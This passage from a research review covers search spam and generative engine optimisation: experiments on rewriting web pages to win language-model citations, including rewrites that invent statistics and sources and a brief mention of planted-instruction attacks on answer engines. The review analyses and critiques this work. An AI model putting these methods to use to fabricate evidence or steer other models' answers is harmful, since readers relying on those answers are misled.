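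They then divided all the sites into 20 groups by PageRank and inspected 50 sites from each. Spam peaked at half of the usable sites in the ninth and tenth groups. When they formed groups of the same sizes by TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. This was a strong result, though one of the authors had judged all the sites, and the spammers in the sample had never had a reason to work around TrustRank. Gyöngyi and colleagues described two ways spammers might do so. They could post links on an unmoderated message board, or set up a *honey pot*, a page with useful content, such as copies of Unix manuals, that attracts links from legitimate sites and hides links to spam. TrustRank would also hurt new sites, because it gives a site with no incoming links a score of zero, however good the site is, unless the expert happens to pick it. More than a third of the sites had no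 incoming links.

Blog comments were an especially easy way to get links from respectable sites. In January 2005, Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced *nofollow*, a tag that blog software could add to any link a visitor posted. Google would give these links no credit, though it stressed that the tag was not a vote against the site. Microsoft and Yahoo, which also ran search engines, supported the idea, as did the makers of WordPress, LiveJournal and other blogging software.

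Nofollow removed the reward for spamming a blog that used it, but the spam kept coming, probably because spammers who posted automatically to thousands of blogs had no need to check which ones used the tag. Fourteen years later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) noted that even Google's own blog had turned off comments despite the tag. The tag also discarded good information, because a link that a knowledgeable gardener recommended in a comment stopped counting toward rankings along with the spam. Later in 2019, Google began to treat nofollow as a hint that it could ignore.

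Spammers could still pay for links. In February 2011 the *New York Times* reported on J.C. Penney, an American department store chain that had ranked first for an implausible range of products over the Christmas season. Boulton (2011), in *Google Punishes J.C. Penney for Gaming Search*, relays the newspaper's main finding that thousands of apparently unrelated sites linked to the store using descriptive link text, and that many seemed to contain only links. The company said it hadn't authorised the links. Google manually demoted the store. According to The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney's Google search secrets* (2011), the store ranked first for "living room furniture" at 7 pm one evening and 68th by 9 pm. J.C. Penney dismissed its search consultants.

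The Drum also cites a study by the advertising network Chitika, in which 34% of Google's traffic went to the first result, about twice the share of the second. The price of links failed to keep buying under control because Google's popularity had made first place worth far more than the price of a few thousand links on sites that few people read.

### From links to content and reputation

Other publishers had found that they could rank well without buying links. *Content farms* worked out what people were searching for and paid freelancers, often about $15 an article, to write something on each topic. The pages matched the query and belonged to large, well-linked sites, so they scored well on both of the older signals. Many were not spam in the ordinary sense, but they contained little useful information. A long page on removing clover, for example, might never explain how to do it.

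Google responded in February 2011 with the *Panda* update, which noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. Google engineers Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts explained the method to *Wired*. The company had asked people to look at sites and answer questions such as whether they would give their children medicine the site recommended. It then built a classifier to separate the sites people trusted from those they did not. This made resemblance to a trusted site a new proxy and gave publishers a reason to imitate the appearance of one.

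The *Penguin* update followed in April 2012. It targeted keyword stuffing and link schemes, and affected about 3% of searches in English. Penguin lowered the rank of sites with suspicious links, whereas nofollow had only withheld credit. That made buying links riskier, but people could game the penalty too, since a business could, at least in principle, harm a competitor by buying bad links for it. Google released a tool for disowning links that October, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to mostly ignore bad links instead of punishing the site.

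Once crude links were worth less, spammers had more reason to look for reputations that already existed. Some ran private blog networks, which are groups of sites that appear independent but have one owner. Others rented space on the sites of well-known, trusted publishers and filled it with sponsored articles that ranked because of the publisher's name. Lily Ray, an SEO specialist interviewed for *Fortune* in *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024), calls this second group "SEO parasites".

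Between May and November 2023, Google moved user-generated content up its results, on the theory that someone with a car problem might prefer to hear from another driver. Ray told Confino that spammers responded by putting links on Reddit, LinkedIn, Google Docs and anywhere else the new system favoured. Like the links people made in 1997, forum posts had been useful partly because few people wrote them with a search engine in mind.

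In March 2024 Google added three categories to its spam policies. *Scaled content abuse* is producing pages in bulk mainly to gain rank, whether people or machines write them. An older rule had targeted automatically generated text, but by then Google had largely stopped judging text by whether a machine wrote it. *Expired domain abuse* is buying a lapsed web address to inherit its reputation, and *site reputation abuse* is the renting of space that Ray described. Google estimated that accompanying changes to its ranking systems had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but it didn't publish the data.

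The SEO agency Amsive compared rankings from late 2023 to mid-2024 and found that affiliate and review sites had lost rankings to online shops and user-generated content. Ray said spammers were already exploiting that kind of user-generated content. Software companies then began publishing "best of" lists that ranked their own products first. Search Engine Land's *Google may be cracking down on self-promotional 'best of' listicles* reports that several of these companies lost 30–50% of their search visibility in January 2026, though Google has not confirmed that the lists were the reason.

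### Product reviews over a year

It is hard to tell from this history whether the updates improved search. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed attempt to find out, examines product reviews. Many review sites earn their money from *affiliate links*, which pay the site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. A reviewer who earns commissions needs visitors more than accuracy, so one would expect a lot of gaming among these sites.

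Bevendorff and colleagues wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Startpage (which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo in August 2022, and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages only by their text, using ClueWeb22B, a collection of the 200 million most popular web pages. They counted affiliate links, measured features of the writing, and manually categorized the sites that came up most often.

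| | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that look like reviews | Spam among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% | – |

ChatNoir, the crudest of the engines compared, returned the least spam. It relies on the kind of signal that keyword stuffing had made unreliable by the 1990s, but hardly anyone optimises for ChatNoir. This is roughly what Goodhart's law would predict, since a signal that nobody targets should stay informative. However, ChatNoir also searched a smaller and older collection and found fewer reviews, so it may have avoided some spam because it was worse at finding what the queries asked for.

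Within the top 20, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average. The correlation between rank and the average number of links was −0.99, but it was calculated from 20 averages, each taken over a very large number of pages, so it can't be used to predict where a single page will rank. Higher-ranked pages were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive, which Bevendorff and colleagues interpret as signs of lower quality. That interpretation is open to doubt, because being easy to read is hardly a fault and longer texts usually repeat more of their words. Affiliate links are also an imperfect measure of quality, since careful product testers use them too.

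The findings on change over time are more convincing. Google made eleven substantial updates during the period. Soon after an update, spam sites tended to disappear from the results, and the pages with the most affiliate links had fewer of them. Affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that Google's updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect, although its results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end than at the start. Bing started out worse but improved more. The number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Vocabulary became more repetitive in the results of all the engines.

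Many news reports took the title as a finding. Potthast (2025), one of the co-authors, later answered its question with a qualified no in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*. Potthast also reports that pages with more than 40 affiliate links were mostly spam on manual inspection, while Google's most link-heavy results stayed fairly steady at 35 to 40 links. Potthast raises the possibility that Google tolerates links up to an unstated limit and that successful sites have learned to stay just below it, though only Google could confirm this. If they have, staying below the limit is now weak evidence of a site's quality.

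A Google spokesperson told Confino that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the overall quality of search. The company also pointed out, correctly on all counts, that Google had improved during the study and had done better than its rivals. According to Potthast, Google also objected that the sample was negligible compared with the number of daily searches. That is a weaker argument, because 7,392 queries are plenty for estimating an average. The choice of queries does limit the study, because they cover shopping but not medicine or history. Schultheiß and colleagues, whom Bevendorff and colleagues cite, provide some evidence on medicine. They found that the more optimised a medical website was, the less expertise users saw in it.

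Nobody seems to have repeated the study since. It ended too early to cover Google's reviews update of November 2023, and Google no longer confirms such updates, according to Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*, which makes the study harder to repeat. The closest later work is *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), which ran more than a million queries several times between October 2023 and September 2024. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates in that time, including those of March 2024, and they had no large effect on the average quality of the domains in the results. This average could hide big changes for particular kinds of query, and a good domain can carry bad pages, as happens when sites rent out space. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025), a study of coding advice, notes that researchers still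 lack a robust and affordable way to track search quality over time.

### Is AI search repeating this history?

The mechanism is the same in AI search, and so are some of the signals, since Google's AI features draw on its core ranking systems. A fix for AI search is therefore unlikely to last much longer than the fixes for links did. But AI search differs from web search in at least three ways, and not all of them support the same prediction.

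The most important difference is that text is now much cheaper to produce. A content farm had to pay for each article, and a link farm needed text to fill its pages. A language model can now write both for next to nothing. Potthast remarks on how much the digital information society has relied on writing being difficult. The effort didn't guarantee quality, but it limited the supply of plausible rubbish. Google used links so that it didn't have to rely on a page's own claims about its merits. An AI system that chooses between passages by reading them gives the page's own text more influence again, at a time when that text is cheap to produce. But such a system reads far better than the search engines of the 1990s, and a block of invisible keywords may not affect its choice.

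*GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that places content for AI systems to find, reports that ordinary search spam also typically requires running or hacking websites and building links to them, and that it depends on users visiting the pages. Spam can reach users through AI systems without a page visit.

The second difference is how much of the competition people can see. In a list of results, a publisher can study the pages ranked above its own and copy them. Outsiders can study the list too, which is how the *New York Times* could look up J.C. Penney's position for one product after another, and how Bevendorff and colleagues could download the top 20. An AI answer doesn't show the pages it left out, which should make copying harder but also makes cheating harder to catch. On balance, this probably favours the people most determined to manipulate the answers, because they can test their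 own page against a rival's as often as they like and see which one a model picks.

Finally, more systems now select which web pages to show or cite. Google has handled around nine in ten web searches for most of the period since Panda, so spammers had one system to study and one company did most of the policing. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that Google's updates might even have caused Bing's improvement in 2023, by making some spam sites not worth maintaining. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI features now all answer questions from the web, and a trick that works on one may fail on another. Spammers lose economies of scale, but a crackdown by one company also does less to make spam unprofitable. The variety gives less protection if the systems' models reward the same features of a page, because a publisher can then write for all of them at once.

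## Which features of a page do language models reward?

Researchers usually test which features of a page language models reward by giving a model a question and a few pages, rewriting one page, and measuring how much that page's share of the answer changes. The first results suggested that adding quotations and statistics would make a page much more visible. Later work has found that these additions help less, and that whether the page matches the question matters much more.

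### Nine ways to rewrite a page

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that gave generative engine optimisation its name. They collected 10,000 queries, from real Google and Bing searches to essay questions from an Oxford college, and saved the text of Google's top five results for each. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote an answer from the five pages and cited its sources after each sentence. The researchers then picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it, and compared the answers from before and after the rewrite. Their scores come from 1,000 queries set aside for testing.

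They tried nine rewriting strategies. Three added quotations, statistics or references to sources. One added more keywords from the query, much as keyword stuffers did in the 1990s. The other five changed the style, making the text more fluent, simpler, more authoritative, more technical or richer in rare words.

Their main measure was each page's *position-adjusted share* of the answer, which gives more credit for a citation near the top. A page's score is

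score = Σ w(s) × e^(−p(s)/N)

where the sum runs over the sentences s that cite the page, w(s) is the number of words in the sentence, p(s) is its position in the answer, and N is the number of sentences. Pages cited in the same sentence split its words equally. Scaling the scores so that they add up to 100% gives the shares.

Suppose an answer has five sentences of 20 words, each citing a different page. Every page accounts for 20% of the words, but the position-adjusted share is 29% for the page cited first and 13% for the page cited last.

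Before any rewriting, the chosen pages had an average share of 19.3%, close to the 20% expected with five pages. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, improving fluency to 24.7% and adding references to 24.6%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%, though another set of results in the same paper shows no change. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried some of the strategies with 200 of the queries on Perplexity, a commercial AI search system, where quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%. But they uploaded the pages as files, so this tested how Perplexity used documents it was given, not whether it would find them.

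In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once. When every page added references, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% on average, and the page ranked first lost 30%. (The fifth page probably started with a smaller share, which would make its percentage gain look larger.) They present this as good news for small websites, which struggle to collect the links that Google rewards. It may be, but links also carry some information about quality, and a few added references outweighed part of it.

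### What "up to 40%" means

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41%, and it is the main source of the claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez notes that people often repeat the figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. It measures the gain from the best of nine strategies in the share of an answer's words that cite a page, weighted by position. The gain applies only when the model already has the page, so the strategy does not help a page that the system never retrieves.

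The experiment didn't measure clicks either. The formula assumes that readers pay more attention to the top of an answer, but no readers took part. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which only 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source it cited. In the earlier example, the garden centre earned 15 citations from 1,000 questions about weedy lawns. At a click rate of 1%, they would bring it 0.15 visits on average, and a longer passage in each of the 15 answers could hardly change that.

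### The same rewrites on newer models

GPT-3.5 is now far out of date, but others have repeated the experiment. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested the nine strategies on the same collection of queries, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writing the answers. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did the same with two models whose weights are public, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the rewritten page's position-adjusted share, in per cent.

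| Rewriting strategy | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Quotations | 27.2 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Statistics | 25.2 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| References | 24.6 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| Fluency | 24.7 | 23.7 | 21.9 | 21.4 |
| Technical terms | 22.7 | 21.2 | 21.4 | 19.5 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
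| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Rare words | 20.5 | 19.2 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.7 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Wu and colleagues took their pages from ClueWeb22, a web archive, instead of from Google, and Sourirajan and colleagues used rewriting prompts from a later paper. Even so, the gain from quotations falls from 41% on GPT-3.5 to between 10% and 19% on the newer models. Adding statistics has almost no effect on Gemini. On Llama, keyword stuffing helps slightly more than adding references, so it may work on some language models despite claims that it doesn't.

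C-SEO Bench, a benchmark by Puerto and colleagues that Martinez reviews, is less favorable to these techniques. It covers two tasks, six subject areas, about 1,900 queries and 16,360 documents, and measures how far rewriting a page moves it up the order in which an answer cites its sources. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area showed a significant improvement, none of them in question answering, and several rewrites moved pages down. If Puerto and colleagues used the usual 5% threshold without correcting for the number of tests, chance alone would produce one or two improvements out of 54. Bagga and colleagues similarly found that ten of 15 common techniques for product pages had no effect or did harm.

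These results are consistent with those of 2023, because a page can take up more of an answer without moving up the order of citations. But publishers have little reason to expect much from paying for a standard rewrite.

### Matching the question

In a study reported in 2024, Wan and colleagues took questions on which web pages disagree and edited the pages to see which changes made a model accept their answer. According to Martinez, the models strongly favoured text that explicitly addressed the question, often more than they favoured marks of credibility that people use, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. This may be the most consistent finding in the field.

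Someone asking whether a weedkiller is safe for dogs might trust a page more if it cites a toxicology study, but the result suggests that a model would give more weight to a page with the heading "Is this weedkiller safe for dogs?" and a direct answer below it. This makes some sense, because a well-referenced page about something else doesn't help the reader. But once every page has the heading, relevance no longer separates reliable pages from unreliable ones.

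Tian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying pages that weren't cited. They took 949 pairs of pages retrieved for the same query, one cited by the model and one not, and had a language model diagnose what was wrong with the uncited page. In 65.5% of cases, the uncited page lacked information that answered the query, as when a question about American tax deadlines retrieved a page about British ones. Another 23.6% had technical faults, such as text that only appears when a script runs. Only 5.4% had the right information but presented it badly. Three people who checked 100 of the diagnoses agreed with 84% of them. The method understates presentation problems because it assigns each page to the first fault it finds and checks presentation late. Still, repairs aimed at the diagnosed fault raised citation rates by 15–40% while changing only 5% of a page's content. The generic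 rewriting methods they compared changed 25% and sometimes reduced citations for pages on niche topics.

*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) reports the largest controlled experiment, with 252,000 trials on six models. In each trial, a model saw two versions of a product review, and the researchers recorded which one it cited first. The experiment tested 18 factors, and the two versions differed in only one of them. GPT-4o had replaced the brand names with invented ones so that a model couldn't favour a brand it knew. Each version came first in half of the trials, except when position was the factor being tested.

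The table shows some of the results as odds. Odds of 3 mean that, for a typical pair, the model cites the first-named version ahead of the other 75% of the time. Odds of 1 mean it has no preference, and odds in the thousands mean it nearly always cites the first-named version ahead.

| Versions compared | Lowest odds among six models | Highest odds |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first or second | 1,795 | over 10,000 |
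| About the right products or unrelated ones | 221 | over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026 or 2019 | 14 | over 10,000 |
| With or without a price | 6.3 | over 10,000 |
| With or without key terms from the query | 6.0 | 40 |
| Confident or hedged wording | 2.7 | 754 |
| Claims with or without evidence | 2.1 | over 10,000 |
| Consistent or self-contradictory | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Organised sections or dense paragraphs | 0.8 | 1.7 |

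Vishwakarma and colleagues call the top four factors "gatekeepers" and say that their odds exceed 100 in every model, but their own figures show odds below 40 for prices in four of the six models and below 100 for dates in two. The result for relevance is also less informative than it looks, because the losing page was about entirely different products. The presence of the query's key terms is the factor closest to what a publisher might change, and it had a solid effect in all the models.

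Formatting hardly mattered. More worryingly, contradicting itself hurt a page less than leaving out the price did. A person comparing two reviews would probably mind a missing price less than conflicting claims about battery life, such as eight hours in one paragraph and 12 in another.

The large effect of position comes partly from the experiment's design. When two pages are almost identical, a model has little besides position to choose between them, and about 86% of answers cited only one page. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, instead showed models eight real pages for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. ChatGPT's model cited a page in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57–59% of answers regardless of position. Position therefore affects which pages some models cite, but it is rarely the deciding factor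 when the pages differ.

### Finding the page before reading it

Nearly all of these experiments give the model its pages directly. SAGEO Arena, a test environment by Kim and colleagues that Martinez describes, adds retrieval and reranking. A rewritten page must rank in the top 20 against 171,003 documents, then in the top ten after reranking, before the model can cite it. Rewriting the main text of pages made them about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 and 16% less likely to reach the top ten. Citations fell by 6%.

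If these figures are relative changes and the model only cites pages in the top ten, then the rewrite made a page that reached the top ten 0.94/0.84 = 1.12 times as likely to be cited. But it also made the page 16% less likely to reach the top ten, so its overall chance of being cited fell by 6%. The added quotations and numbers probably made the page match the query less closely, and retrieval depends on that match.

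The best evidence from commercial systems supports the same conclusion. Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity between June and September 2026. Most were about US home internet providers, and the rest about specialised business software. To avoid confusing a good page with a popular website, they compared pages only with others on the same site.

This matters for the advice consultants give. Across all websites, pages about home internet that had a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations. When pages on the same website were compared, those with the block received 3% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Well-cited websites simply use such blocks more often. The same was true of summary boxes, named authors, page speed and the hidden labels that describe a page's content to search engines.

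Pages that matched people's questions more closely were still cited more than other pages on the same site. A page had 15.5% more citations if its best paragraph was one standard deviation closer in meaning to the questions, and a closer title was associated with 14.1% more. Newer pages did slightly better, but not consistently, so dates seem to matter less when pages differ in other ways than they did in the two-page experiment, where they were decisive.

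Together, the page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. How often and how highly ChatGPT's own search retrieved a page explained 32%. This comparison slightly understates the effect of content, because content partly determines retrieval. In the business software market, the gap was smaller (30% for retrieval and 10% for page features) and could have been due to chance. But ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had returned. It consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three, choosing 44% of those its search ranked first and only 3.5% of those ranked between 11th and 20th.

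For the queries that ChatGPT wrote, 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results. Gemini uses Google Search, yet 93% of the pages it cited were also missing from the top 50. Query fan-out therefore explains less of the gap between AI answers and ordinary search results than one might expect, at least for these systems.

Chen and Koudas used the developer versions of the products, which ran small models and may not behave like the public versions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, studied the ChatGPT website. They asked 80 questions 20 times each with two versions of ChatGPT and recorded what it retrieved. More than 40% of the pages turned up in only one of the 20 runs, and fewer than 10% turned up in at least 14. ChatGPT was more likely to cite a page in a given run if that page came up often in the other runs. A page's position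 in the retrieved list only modestly predicted whether ChatGPT would cite it. Even after 15th place, ChatGPT cited about a fifth of the pages, counting supporting pages attached to a source it had chosen. Google's results and those from OpenAI's developer version together contained only about a quarter of the pages ChatGPT cited.

### Learning what a model prefers

People came up with the nine original strategies by guessing. AutoGEO, a system built by Wu and colleagues, finds a model's preferences automatically. For each of thousands of queries, it takes the page that contributed most to the answer and the page that contributed least. A language model explains how the two pages differ, and further steps condense the explanations into short rules, merge similar rules and discard doubtful ones. A typical rule is to cover all the key aspects of a topic. A model then rewrites pages to follow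 the rules.

When Gemini wrote answers to research questions, rewriting a page with Wu and colleagues' method raised its share of the answer from 20.2% to 43.8%. The best of the nine older strategies reached 27.8%, and two attacks that plant instructions to the model in the page reached about 31%. Wu and colleagues also trained a small model to do the rewriting for less than 1% of the cost, and it reached 38.5%.

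They found that the rules were largely the same for different models. Any two of Gemini, GPT and Claude shared between 79% and 84% of their themes, which suggests that a publisher could write for several AI systems at once. The rules differed much more by subject. The rules for shopping queries shared only 35–40% of their themes with those for general questions, and favoured step-by-step guidance over explanation.

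Wu and colleagues call their method cooperative because the answers stayed about as good by most of their measures. Among the exceptions, a score for how faithfully the answers reflected their sources fell from 96.5 to 85.0 when a Claude model answered the research questions. The training of the small model penalised rewrites that departed from the original page, but this penalty doesn't stop a rewrite from repeating false claims in the original.

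*Think Before Writing* (Liu and Xu, 2026) presents a system called FeatGEO, which describes a page by 13 features, such as its length, the density of its statistics and how authoritative its tone is. A language model writes a new page to fit each combination of features. FeatGEO tests these pages against competitors, keeps the combinations that do best on visibility and quality, varies them slightly and repeats the process for eight rounds. Liu and Xu report that this consistently increased visibility, and that what a page contained mattered more than isolated wording changes.

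Liu and Xu's comparison also casts doubt on the earlier methods. When they placed an advertiser's page alongside Google's top five results, all nine of the 2023 strategies reduced the page's share of the answer. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, the share fell from 13.3% to between 10.9% and 12.2%. AutoGEO also reduced it. However, Sourirajan and colleagues found that AutoGEO raised a page's share from 20.0% to 27.2% on gpt-oss-120b. The results may differ because Liu and Xu started from pages that GPT-4o-mini had generated. Such pages are already fluent and tidy, so another rewrite has little to improve and may well make them worse.

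### Do models prefer machine-written text?

Language models assign high probability to the kind of text they write, and they might favor pages written that way for that reason alone. Human writers would then lose visibility even if their pages were just as good, and every publisher would have a reason to rewrite its text with a model.

The fluency rewrites offer some support for this. The instruction was to make the text flow better without changing the content, so the rewrites presumably changed mostly the wording. The share rose by 28% on GPT-3.5 and 22% on Gemini, where fluency rewriting was the best of the nine strategies. The gains in 2026 were smaller, at 9% on gpt-oss-120b and 6% on Llama.

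But a machine also wrote the versions with rare words, and those gained only 1% on gpt-oss-120b and lost 3% on Llama. If machine wording were a large advantage in itself, these pages should have benefited too, unless the rare words cancelled it out. The pages that Liu and Xu generated with GPT-4o-mini also did poorly against ordinary web pages. Six pages competed, so an equal share would be 16.7%, but the generated pages got 13.3% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, 8.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.2% with Qwen-plus, a model from Alibaba. However, their competitors were Google's top five results, which may have contained better information.

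None of these experiments isolates the effect of authorship. Doing so would require comparing human and machine versions of the same page, with the same facts, length and place in the list. Vishwakarma and colleagues controlled for those three factors, but GPT-4o produced both versions in each pair. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that some models reward clear, fluent text that answers the question. Machines can now produce such text in any quantity, whether or not the models favor it for being machine-written.

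### Which features are cheap to fake?

Most of the on-page features that models reward are easy to fake. In about a minute, a site owner can write a title that matches a common question, change the date from 2019 to 2026, or delete every "probably". A false price is as easy to write as a true one, though customers will notice it when they try to pay.

Statistics, quotations and references belong in the same group, even though they look more substantial. Running a weedkiller trial is expensive, but inventing its results costs nothing, and a model that has only the page can't distinguish invented results from real ones.

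In the founding experiment of 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues let the model that rewrote the pages invent evidence. Their instructions for adding statistics say, "Addition of fake data is expected." Those for quotations ask for more quotes "even though fake and artificial", and those for references allow made-up sources that sound plausible. In one of the paper's examples, a page about Swiss chocolate gained 132% in visibility after the rewrite credited a figure to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group". In another, a page about robots gained 65.5% after the model inserted a "staggering 70% increase" in their use. The gains are therefore largely evidence that unverified quotations and figures raise visibility, and the experiment didn't compare them with real ones.

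Similarly, the 2026 experiment used fictional brands, so when a review backed its claims with tests or certificates, no model could have checked them against existing information. A deployed system might do better by comparing several pages or recognising an implausible number. Researchers have planted invented claims to test whether such systems catch them.

Other rewarded features depend on people outside the website and are harder to fake. Chen and Koudas found that pages linked from more websites were cited more than other pages on the same site, though this pattern appeared mainly in Gemini. They counted the links afterwards, so the citations may have come before the links. Businesses can still buy links, as they did in web search.

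A name that the model already recognizes is even harder to acquire, because a small firm can't fake decades of press coverage. In one of their experiments, Chen and Koudas gave models product profiles under various brand names and told them that the names were random and meant nothing. The same profile reached the top three of ChatGPT's recommendations in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Name recognition therefore has a different weakness as a signal, since it rewards a firm's reputation even when its product is no better. Small software vendors that the models barely recognized depended instead on other websites. If an answer cited an outside page that mentioned such a vendor, the odds that ChatGPT would name the vendor were about 40 times higher.

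AutoGEO shows that a small model running on an ordinary processor can produce most of the signals in the text with one rewrite. The method doesn't require the page to be true. Honest publishers may even be at a disadvantage because they hedge when their evidence is uncertain. For example, a careful writer might report that a weedkiller removed "perhaps 60 to 70%" of the clover in a dry-weather trial. When Vishwakarma and colleagues tested confident wording against hedged wording, every model tended to cite the confident wording first, by odds that ranged from about 3 to more than 700.

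## What happens when many writers optimise for the same model?

Most experiments on what wins citations change one page and leave competing pages as they were. The garden centre can learn from them what it would gain if it alone added, say, a summary for language models, but its competitors can read the same advice and buy the same tools. Martinez points out that this breaks an assumption behind ordinary before-and-after tests, that changing one page doesn't affect the others.

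### Gains that cancel out

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, varied the number of competitors that use the same technique. They took shopping queries with up to ten competing product descriptions, applied a technique to one description, then to two, and so on up to all ten. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. They tried this with the two techniques that had worked best for a single page. One puts a summary for the model at the top of the page, and the other combines seven changes of style. (These two account for all three of the significant improvements that Puerto and colleagues found in their 54 tests. They corrected for the number of tests within each subject area, so chance is an unlikely explanation.)

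When only one retail product had the summary, that product moved up an average of 0.36 places in the order the answer cited its sources. The gain shrank steadily as more sellers used the technique and approached zero when all of them did.

If an answer cites all ten pages, their average position is 5.5 whatever the sellers do. A simple model reproduces what happens as more sellers add the summary. Assume that the summary moves a page up by 0.04 places for each rival without one, and moves that rival down by the same amount. A lone adopter gains 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 places. With five adopters, each gains 0.20 places and each of the other five pages loses 0.20. With ten, no page gains. Yet at every stage a page is 0.36 places better off with the summary than without it, so no seller has a reason to stop using it.

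Sourirajan and colleagues found that an unoptimised page's share of the answer fell from about 20% to 18% when its rivals rewrote theirs. The standard rewriting methods also became less effective as the proportion of optimised competitors rose from zero to 80%. At 80%, a page that used a single strategy had a smaller share than it would have had if nobody had optimised. Sourirajan and colleagues' own method, which examines the competing pages before choosing a combination of strategies, did better, and its lead over another automated method grew slightly under competition. Publishers therefore have a reason to keep buying newer methods.

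Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Competitive Retrieval* that when writers compete for several queries at once, as most websites do, there may be no equilibrium, so the competition may never settle down.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

When publishers' gains from optimising cancel out, they have wasted their money, but readers lose nothing if the best pages still come first. Gao and colleagues built the CHASE simulation to test how repeated rewriting affects the link between ranking and quality. They took documents from C-SEO Bench, with 20 queries in each of six subject areas and five to ten documents per query, and put them through 20 rounds of rewriting.

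At the start of each round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times, from a different starting order each time, and the simulation averages the results.

The simulation then identifies what the winners, the top 10% of documents in each subject area, have in common. It measures 25 features of each document, such as word count, number of paragraphs, density of statistics and similarity to the query. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, finds the five features that best separate the winners from the rest. The winners' average values on those features become the target.

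Next, GPT-5.4-mini rewrites some of the losers to bring them closer to the target. For example, if the winners average six paragraphs and a losing document has two, the model has to break up the text. On average, a loser has a 29% chance of being rewritten in each round, and winners stay as they are. Under its instructions, the model must keep all the facts and invent none, and the simulation discards any rewrite that changes the length by more than half.

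At the start and after every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Gao and colleagues used models from three companies so that the judge would not score its own writing or rankings.

The ranking stands in for visibility in AI answers. To test this assumption, Gao and colleagues also had Gemini write answers with citations. A cited document had outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time.

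The main measure is *quality–ranking alignment*, the correlation between a document's closeness to the winners' profile and its quality score. An alignment of zero means that resembling the winners does not predict quality. Over the 20 rounds, alignment fell in all six subject areas, by an average of 0.068 (range 0.018 to 0.107).

| | Alignment at start | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 | Round 20 | Quality at start | Quality at end |
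|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.078 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.077 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.108 | 0.074 | 0.191 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

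Average quality hardly changed. The largest change was a fall of 0.18 points for books, and quality rose for retail products. But the rewriting made the winners' features a poorer guide to which documents were good. In every subject area, the regression on the 25 features separated winners from losers more accurately at the end than at the start.

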